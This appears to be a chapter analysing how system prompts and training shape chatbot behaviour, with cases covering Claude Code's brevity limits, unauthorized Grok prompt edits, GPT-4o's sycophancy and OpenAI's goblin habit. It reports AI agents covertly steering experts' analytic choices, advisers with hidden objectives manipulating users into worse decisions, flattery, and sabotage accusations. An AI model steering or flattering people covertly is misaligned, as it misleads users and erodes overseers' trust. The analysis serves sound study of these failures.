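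Real instructions are more varied than those in either test. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions for AI agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, some of them conditional. According to Kutomanov, even the best models tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of these instructions. The way a developer checks compliance can hide such failures. Kutomanov also reports that when researchers gave models ten instructions at once, 65.7% of answers satisfied all ten when a second model judged them, but only 21.3% did when a program checked them.

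### The word limits in Claude Code

An instruction about style can also lower the quality of work that it doesn't mention. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A much smaller drop occurred in a widely used product in April 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how the company's tests failed to detect it.

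Claude Code writes short messages to the user between its tool calls. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The company says this makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten the output, Anthropic changed the model's training and how the product displays reasoning, and added two limits to the system prompt. The first was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", with no exception. The second was to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

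Anthropic tested the new line for several weeks and found no drop in performance on the evaluations it ran, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Later, while investigating complaints about Claude Code, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the new line. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

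The complaints had begun in early March, well before the prompt changed, and two other faults caused the early ones. On March 4 Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it had introduced a feature to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

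Each fault affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

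According to Anthropic's dates, both faults were resolved before the word limits were introduced, so they could not have lowered quality between April 16 and 20. But they had already caused six weeks of complaints, which made a new problem hard to notice. Anthropic also introduced the limits on the same day it released Opus 4.7, so users who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the new model.

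Anthropic promised several new controls:

- a broad set of evaluations, run separately for each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt
- continued tests of what each line does, and new tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes
- guidance in its own CLAUDE.md file, which Claude reads when it works on the company's code, to apply a change meant for one model only to that model
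- for any change that might make the model less capable, a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release, which starts with a small share of users
- more staff using exactly the version that customers have
- a better version of its automated code reviewer

The last two mainly address the deletion bug. When Anthropic later gave its reviewer the faulty code with enough context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

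InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a user found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after April 20. The user wrote a script to counteract five faults they attributed to the prompt and the model's training, and reported better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script changed several things at once, including how often the model reread its sources. The remaining instructions don't contradict Anthropic, which said it had withdrawn the word limits, not every line about brevity.

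### Whether a 3% drop matters

Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many tasks it contains, and "3%" could mean three percentage points or 3% of the original score. Suppose it had 500 tasks, the model normally solved 80% of them, and the drop was three points. If the two runs were independent, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. If Anthropic ran ten such evaluations, at least one would show such a drop by chance about 72% of the time. But the same evaluation showed the drop for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On the same assumptions, at least one of the ten would show such a drop for both models about 13% of the time. Anthropic also tested several lines, which made a chance drop more likely, though it may have repeated its runs to reduce the noise.

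If the drop was real, few users could have detected it on their own. A programmer who gave Claude Code 20 tasks a day would have had two or three more failures over the four days. Across a million tasks a day, however, there would be 30,000 more failures. The average can also include a much larger loss in one kind of work, since a drop of 30 points on a tenth of the tasks would lower the overall score by the same three points.

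Withdrawing the limits was reasonable even on uncertain evidence, since the main drawback was longer output. But a drop of this size probably explains only a small part of the complaints, most of which came before April 16.

### Less room to write

Anthropic does not explain why the limits made Claude Code worse, but they may have left the model less room to reason. If the model writes that a test fails because a date is missing, that conclusion stays in the text and can guide its next edit. With only 25 words between tool calls, it may leave such conclusions out.

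However, these models also reason in separate text, which the limits did not mention. The explanation works only if the visible messages contribute something that this reasoning does not, or if the model also shortened its reasoning in response to the limits.

Some evidence suggests that visible text helps. OpenAI says that when GPT-5 uses its minimal reasoning setting, asking for a brief summary of its thinking improves results on harder tasks, and asking for thorough updates between tool calls improves its work as an agent. Claude Code was using higher reasoning settings in April, so its visible messages may have mattered less. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72% when it could write freely, using about 6,000 tokens per answer, and 53% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. However, a hard limit on all output may cut off a model before it reaches an answer,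 while a request for brevity lets it finish.

Other experiments found that brevity can help. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, selected 115 problems that small models solved more often than large ones. Asking for brief answers (under 50 words for mathematics) raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points. The selection exaggerates this benefit, because the large models did badly on these problems and always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so almost any change in the prompt could have corrected some of the errors. Brevity also did not narrow the gap between small and large models on reading comprehension, and accuracy fell when models had to give only the answer. *SEER* (2025) tested a system prompt asking for concise reasoning and found that accuracy stayed the same or rose in several cases, though the effect varied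 by model.

Anthropic says the limits hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not describe, so they may also have clashed with another instruction. Counting words may have interfered with the work too, as the formatting requirement did with arithmetic in Mittal's experiment.

Anthropic could test these explanations by measuring how much the model reasons with and without the limits, and by trying each limit separately. It could also let the model write freely and have the program shorten the messages shown to the user. If quality recovered, the likely cause of the drop would be that the model had too little room to write. Anthropic has published no such results, so its account shows at most that the limits lowered a score, not why.

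Developers can also ask for brevity only where they want it. The makers of Cursor, a code editor, found GPT-5's messages too long but its code too terse, with many single-letter variable names. According to OpenAI, they set the model's general verbosity to low and added a line to the prompt asking for "high verbosity for writing code". The messages became shorter and the code more readable.

### The reduction of July 2026

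On July 24, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. It also replaced the rule "default to writing no comments" with an instruction to look at the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

The new wording avoids a conflict when a team wants detailed comments, because the team's existing code gives the model examples of them. It also leaves more to the model's judgment, and in a project with poor comments it could lead the model to write more poor ones.

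Anthropic moved some of the missing text elsewhere. Instructions for reviewing and verifying code are now in skills that the model loads when needed, and the model looks up the full descriptions of some tools only when it needs them. Anthropic also deleted instructions that appeared in both the main prompt and a tool's description. It deleted examples of how to use tools as well, having found that they limited what newer models tried.

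In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's announcement, says that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, that prompts grew as models became better at understanding them, and that they are now shrinking again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly says that shorter prompts usually work better, and that instructions written for older models can add noise or make answers mechanical. One such instruction, in Cursor's prompt, was "Be THOROUGH when gathering information". It helped older models, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks for things it already knew.

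This advice is consistent with Arize's finding that models can follow thousands of simple instructions. A model may be able to follow a long prompt but still do better without the lines that are wrong for the task. Mason cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files written by language models made coding agents perform worse and cost more.

Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations" from the July reduction. It also found no regression during the weeks of testing before April 16, but a broader set of evaluations later revealed one. The July tests may well have been better, since Anthropic had since promised wider testing, but it does not say in the announcement which evaluations it used or how small a loss they could detect. With 500 tasks and an 80% success rate, a loss of two or three percentage points could easily be mistaken for random variation.

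Coding evaluations may also miss the rare accidents that the old rules were meant to prevent. Shihipar writes that Anthropic originally gave Claude Code strong guidance to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files. If removing a rule caused one such accident in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of showing none.

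## Hidden and unauthorized changes to what a chatbot favours

Anthropic's word limits unintentionally lowered the quality of Claude Code's work. Other system prompt edits are wrong even though they work as intended, such as the line that told the shop's chatbot to praise the house brand and hide who owns it.

Suppose the shop's chatbot starts recommending the house-brand kettle to nearly everyone. Anyone investigating has three questions to answer:

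- Did the text ask for it? The prompt may tell the model to favor the house brand, or the model may do so for another reason, such as a longer description in the catalogue.
- Did the organization approve the text? An employee may have added the line without asking anyone.
- Could the customer know? The chat window may carry a notice about house brands, or the customer may have no way to find out.

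Whether a change to a system prompt was approved is a separate question from whether it was disclosed. A manager can approve a line that customers are never told about, and an employee can add an unapproved line to a prompt that anyone can read. xAI says the latter happened to Grok in February 2025.

### Grok and the sources critical of Musk and Trump

Grok 3, which xAI released that month, could base its answers on web pages and posts from X, and its system prompt included instructions for using them. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that several X users noticed a new line in that prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

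This line changes which sources the model uses for its answer. A model that follows it can summarize the remaining sources accurately, so a user who checks the answer against them will find no mistake, even though the omissions slant the answer.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the edit on February 23. He said an employee had made it because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In another post he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". According to The Decoder (2025), he also called the change "obviously not in line with our values". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved at any point, but this whole account comes from the company itself.

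Users could find the line because xAI did not try to hide Grok's prompt. Windows Central quotes Babuschkin's explanation that users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok". He argued that the system had worked as it should. That is fair about detection, but the lack of a second check explains the incident better than the employee's previous job does, because one employee had changed what Grok would tell every user about the company's owner without anyone else's agreement.

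### Grok on South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the bot that answers posts on X. For several hours afterward, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including replies to questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's earnings, and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

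xAI published an explanation the next day. In the wording that VentureBeat reproduces, an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of the company's policies and values. The statement did not quote the line. The text therefore asked for the claims, but it is unclear whether it asked for them in a reply about baseball. The author may have told the model to raise the subject everywhere, or only how to respond when it came up, in which case the model applied the instruction too widely.

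The replies revealed the edit because they were irrelevant. If the bot had made the same claims only in threads about South African politics, users could have taken them for its ordinary answers, and the edit might have lasted much longer.

xAI said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". In code review, a second person reads and approves an edit before it goes live, which should have stopped the change. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not say how anyone got around the review. At many companies, an employee might write directly to the live system, use an override meant for emergencies, or get approval from a colleague who doesn't read the edit. Each of these needs a different fix, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI fixed the right one.

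xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invite comments on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Of the remedies, only the new checks could prevent an unapproved edit, since publication and monitoring just help people notice one afterwards. The checks also need to cover everything that can put text into the prompt, including code updates. Less than two months later, according to xAI, a code update brought old instructions back into use and Grok posted antisemitic replies.

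Review also doesn't prevent a slant that the company's leaders want. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were adjusting Grok's answers for political reasons. If they wanted to do so and followed the procedure, their instruction would pass review, and the approval would show who was responsible for it but not whether users should accept it.

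### Asking the bot about its prompt

Many users investigate a strange answer by asking the chatbot what its instructions are, which worked with Grok in February but not in May. etn.se reproduces Grok's reasoning from 3:41 a.m. on February 23, in which the line about Musk and Trump appears in a list of other instructions, and Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. In May, according to Engadget, CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had specifically programmed it to promote "white genocide", and Grok denied it. xAI then announced that someone had changed the prompt.

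A model can often copy its system prompt word for word, but it can also make instructions up. If a user asks about a secret political instruction, the model may invent one because that is a likely continuation of the conversation. The prompt may also include an instruction to keep its contents confidential. And a model can't copy a line that has been removed from its prompt, as would be the case if xAI had removed the line before CNBC asked Grok about it.

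Suppose 1 in 100 chatbots has a hidden political instruction. Suppose also that, when asked, 70% of the chatbots with such an instruction report it, and 10% of those without one falsely report having one. Among 10,000 chatbots, there would be 70 true reports and 990 false ones, so only about 7% of the reports would be true. A denial would also be weak evidence, because 30 of the 100 chatbots with an instruction would deny having one.

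The evidence is stronger if several people get the same sentence in separate conversations without suggesting the wording, because invented instructions would usually vary. A record of the text the application sent is better still, but only the developer has it.

Without that record, users can't easily rule out a hidden change even when tests find no sign of one. In November 2026, users on X accused Claude of deliberately doing poor work on AI development tasks. *Sabotiert Claude beim Coden?* (Schock, 2026) describes a preliminary study of 295 sessions by Xinya Du of the University of Texas at Dallas. Du found that Claude worked longer when certain cues were present, but found no solid evidence that it worked worse. Anthropic rejected the accusation, but acknowledged that invisible safeguards had been active shortly after it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. A company can build such safeguards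 with a system prompt, training or a separate program, and users see only the answers. Because Anthropic has kept safeguards invisible before, it will find it harder to convince users that nothing else is hidden.

### An experiment with a hidden lean

Grok's May edit was crude enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic tested a much subtler kind of hidden instruction on specialists and published the results on October 27, 2026, in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*. For the accompanying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, analyze a dataset with Claude Code.

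The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. It required a gain in productivity of about 3% to 4%, but did not define productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices that each analyst had to make before recommending anything:

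- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare how enrolled farms and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms only, or on the full membership
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, so the choices could determine whether the service met the board's requirement.

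For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and a hidden system prompt told the agent which side to take. A fifth coin flip determined its side for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

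Participants chose the agent's side in 86% of the four analytical decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a coin flip matches a person's own preference half the time. To see how many decisions the coin actually changed, let a be the share of people who choose option A when the agent favors A, and b the share who choose A when the agent favors B. If both situations are equally common, the share who follow the agent is

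(a + (1 − b)) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate a − b at 72 percentage points, which means that 86% of choices matched the agent's. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option anyway, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's.

Participants switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued against the side they had already taken, about 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

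The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 people, the estimate is imprecise, and the p-value corresponds to a range of about −1 to 35 points. However, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, a developer can influence a conclusion without mentioning it in the prompt, by influencing the steps that lead to it.

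### Whether the analysts noticed

According to KIberblick, no participant suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly verbatim, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The 15% figure is not very surprising, since people justifying a statistical method normally give reasons for the method and don't say who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

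The agent influenced people by "making the case for only one option", usually before they had taken a position, and it did not need to lie. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A reviewer looking for errors would have found none in the resulting choices, because both options were sound.

The agent seems to have improved the work in other respects. Eleven further analysts worked without it, and 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports serious flaws in 55% of their analyses (six of 11), compared with 6% of those done with the agent (three of 50). The comparison is weak because the 11 may have differed from the others in skill. They chose to work without the agent, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Even so, a firm could reasonably prefer the agent with its hidden bias to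 no agent.

The experiment has several limits. It used one task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, participants had little to lose by following the agent, because either option was defensible and no real farm depended on the result. Lasser (2026) suggests in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and the slant fits their own biases. If so, the 86% figure is probably too high for decisions people care about.

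A hidden line does not always change the result. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents analyzed whether immigration reduces support for social policy. An earlier study had found that human researchers' results on this question varied with their prior beliefs. When the agents were given an anti-immigration belief in the prompt, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. An instruction to argue for a particular side, like the one in Anthropic's prompt, is probably much more effective at changing what people decide than a belief supplied in this way.

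### Whether disclosure is enough

Every system prompt favours something. An instruction to give short answers, for example, favours customers in a hurry over those who want detail. A chatbot with no instructions is not neutral either, because training has already given it preferences. When Anthropic's agent worked on the farming data without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

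Some people conclude that a slant doesn't by itself make a prompt illegitimate, since every prompt has one, even an empty prompt. They object only when the people affected don't know about the slant. Customers who don't know that a chatbot favors house brands will mistake its advertising for advice, and won't know to discount it, ask about other brands or shop elsewhere.

Lasser considers how a company could steer openly by writing its values into the prompt of every agent its staff use. Each employee would remain free to decide, but the prompt would steer the company as a whole. Anyone inspecting the prompt could then see whether the company had committed to the responsibility it advertises on its website. Lasser also asks whether citizens might vote on parts of a government's system prompt.

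All prompts have some slant, but that does not make all slants equally acceptable. Every salesperson has an interest too, and that does not make it acceptable to sell a dangerous heater. Disclosure is useful only if people can act on it. The participants in Anthropic's experiment did not know about the lean, so we cannot tell from the 86% figure how many would have followed it after a warning. A general warning might not have helped much, because it would not have told them which arguments the agent was leaving out.

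Some slants harm people whether or not a company discloses them. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues ran a trial with 233 people, first described in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) and published in a journal in September 2026. In everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, participants chose among four options, one of which was best. They consulted either a neutral AI adviser, one with a hidden objective to promote a worse option, or one with both that objective and a set of known influence tactics.

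Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the slanted advisers multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding influence tactics to the hidden objective did no further harm. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two slanted advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that relied on customer ratings would therefore have trouble noticing a harmful slant.

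The objective in this trial was hidden, and disclosing it might have protected some participants. But a sentence in the terms of use would not make it acceptable to steer someone who needs a weight-loss medication toward a worse one. People who are ill, distressed or very young are the least able to discount bad advice, which is a reason for fixed protections like those in Anthropic's constitution.

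Open steering can also cause harm that no single user would notice. Lasser warns that it could make decisions across an organization less varied, so that one mistake would spread everywhere. Publishing the prompt would not remove that danger, nor would it reveal a slant that a provider had trained into the model.

Confidentiality can also be legitimate. A shop may keep its fraud checks secret because a thief could use them, and an examination service must hide the answers from the students it is testing. Anthropic's experiment depended on secrecy because participants who knew about the coin flips would have behaved differently. A company can often protect such details and still admit that they exist. The shop, for example, can tell customers that it checks for false refund claims without publishing its rules for detecting them.

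An instruction therefore does not always need to be disclosed in full, and disclosure alone does not always make it acceptable. The people affected should know about any interest that would change how much they trust the advice, and the instruction should still be acceptable once they know.

### The house-brand kettle

The shop's chatbot could come to favor the house-brand kettle in four ways:

| What happened | Did the text ask for it? | Did the shop approve it? | Could the customer know? |
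|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue describes the house kettle at greater length, and the model picks it more often | No | Nobody decided | No |
| A marketing employee adds "Recommend our own brand first" one evening | Yes | No | No |
| The management approves that line and tells no customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The management approves it, and the chat window says "This assistant favors our own brands" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

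If the catalogue is the cause, the shop doesn't need to look for a culprit. It should even out the descriptions or tell the model to compare products by their features. If an employee added the line, the shop should remove it and find out how it went live without a second person's approval, because disciplining the employee alone would not stop someone else from doing the same.

If management approves a line in the prompt without telling customers, the line passes every internal check, and customers may still give the chatbot good ratings. The shop can correct this by putting a notice beside the chat, so that customers see it before they take the advice. It should also tell the model to answer truthfully when a customer asks who makes the kettle or why the chatbot recommended it. The shop can still keep its profit margins and its prompt's exact wording confidential.

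The notice doesn't determine how strong the preference may be. The instruction "Recommend our own brand first" applies even to a customer whose hands shake and who needs a kettle that pours without being lifted. If only a rival brand makes one and the shop stocks it, the chatbot should recommend that kettle. A better instruction would be "If two products suit the customer equally well, suggest ours and say that it is ours". Customers with no particular needs would still hear about the house brand first.

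Even that line would be unacceptable if the shop knew that its kettle sometimes failed to switch off. A customer who reads the notice learns that the shop has an interest in the sale, but not that the kettle is dangerous. The shop would have to stop selling the kettle, because no wording of the prompt or the notice could make it safe to recommend.

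## Prompt or training: finding the cause and choosing the fix

The shop can read every line of its prompt and still not know why its chatbot behaves oddly. Suppose the chatbot starts calling every customer's choice "brilliant". The cause may be an instruction in the prompt to be warm, or the provider may have trained the model on ratings from users who liked praise. It could also be both, if a mild instruction to be warm has a strong effect on a model already trained toward praise.

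### Changing one thing at a time

To separate these explanations, a tester holds the model fixed and changes the prompt, then holds the prompt fixed and changes the model. Suppose the shop added the line "Be warm" in the same week that it moved to the provider's new model. It runs the same 500 conversations on all four combinations and counts the replies that praise the customer's choice:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
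|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 4% |
| New model | 10% | 40% |

The new line doubles the odds of praise on the old model and multiplies them by six on the new one. Neither change alone would have brought praise close to 40%, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. But the table shows that removing the line would reduce praise to 10%, and returning to the old model would reduce it to 4%.

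The shop can test an old prompt at any time, but an old model only if the provider still offers it. The shop may not know that the model has changed, because providers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

Adding a line against an unwanted behavior doesn't show that the prompt caused it, even if the behavior fades. "Do not flatter customers" can reduce flattery whether the prompt or training caused it. Deleting an existing line is more informative, as when Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one at a time. If the behavior stops, the line was necessary for it, though training may have been necessary too.

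### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised whatever they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The first explanation to circulate was that the system prompt had caused the problem. After the initial fix, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the fix, both extracted by a user. The earlier one included "Try to match the user's vibe", while the later one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded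 or sycophantic flattery". The line about the user's vibe looked like an obvious cause, and it resembles the line about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts a few months later.

On May 2, OpenAI gave a different explanation. The update had combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a shorter post on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic, Fortune reported.

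In the May account, the prompt edit is only a stopgap. OpenAI made it late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If they were right, the line was already there before the new model brought the flattery, which points to training. However, the two prompts Willison compared date from before and after the fix, not the update, so they can't show whether some other line changed at launch, which may be what McLaughlin had in mind.

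OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that the company restored the older model and also adjusted the prompt used with it, so the end of the flattery doesn't show whether training or the prompt caused it. The new prompt ran on the faulty model for only about a day, and OpenAI published no figures on how much it helped.

Training was probably the main cause. OpenAI could see its training data and test results, and it described a specific way the changes could have produced flattery. McLaughlin's short post contained no such evidence or explanation. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the old prompt may have contributed if the new model responded to the line about the user's vibe with more flattery than the old model had. OpenAI also found that the notes ChatGPT saves about users sometimes made the flattery worse. Those notes are a third possible source of odd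 behavior, separate from the developer's instructions and the model's weights.

### The goblins

OpenAI published much better evidence about a stranger habit in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" could be charming. They became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered.

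ChatGPT applied this personality through a system prompt that described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor." The prompt included instructions to undercut pretension through "playful use of language" and to enjoy the world's strangeness. The passages OpenAI quotes do not mention goblins.

Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of replies contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of replies gives the relative rates:

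Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

Other: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

On average, replies with the Nerdy personality contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as replies without it.

That ratio alone doesn't show that the prompt caused the difference. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often, and a single reply about such a game can mention a goblin ten times. The ratio also doesn't show whether the prompt would have had this effect on any model, or only on one whose training had linked nerdiness with goblins.

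OpenAI therefore looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of replies, and it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would favor creatures only about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance. The signal may have rewarded playfulness in general, and goblins may simply be common in playful replies.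 OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same replies and scoring them again. In either case, training would make goblins more frequent, and even a slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each round raised the odds of a goblin by 5%, a hundred rounds would raise them about 130-fold.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that goblin mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Suppose a model starts with one goblin mention per 100 replies under the Nerdy prompt and one per 7,800 otherwise. If training multiplies both rates by ten, they become one per 10 and one per 780. The prompt still makes goblins 78 times as frequent, but users who never chose the personality now see them ten times as often as before.

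OpenAI believes later training strengthened the habit. Companies often reuse a model's outputs as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model may therefore have learned the habit again from text an earlier model wrote.

The company's next steps roughly matched the two halves of the basic test. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The shares above imply that total mentions fell by about two thirds, if former Nerdy users then received ordinary replies. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. The drop in GPT-5.4 shows that the prompt mattered, and the higher rate in GPT-5.5 shows that training could produce goblins without the prompt.

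In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of spread in two small open models by training them to mention goblins under one system prompt and then testing them under others. Llama 3.1 8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60% of replies under that prompt and in 50% under others.

They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behavior under other prompts. Training that changes the persona should therefore affect many conversations. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state before training. They trained 120 models, one for each combination of 15 prompts, four habits and the two original models. The farther a prompt moved the activations, the more the new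 habit stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama.

Training under a playful persona should therefore keep goblins mostly to replies given under that persona, and in one of these experiments it did. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. OpenAI's Nerdy prompt seems similar, but goblins also appeared without it, possibly because OpenAI trains its models in many stages. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then repeated the training under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Reusing goblin-filled replies as general training examples may have had a similar effect on GPT-5.5. The comparison is loose because the small models learned from examples that always contained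 a goblin, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward that favored them.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked a question about the same conflict and found that 54 of the answer's 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

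Grok probably had no instruction to consult Musk, although that would be the simplest explanation. When Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of controversial questions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can leave things out when it copies its prompt.

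The effect of wording is further evidence that Grok had no instruction to check Musk's views on controversial subjects. When Willison replaced "Who do you support" with "Who should one support", Grok gave a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. Such an instruction should have applied to both questions. These were single runs, though, so the difference may be partly due to chance. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

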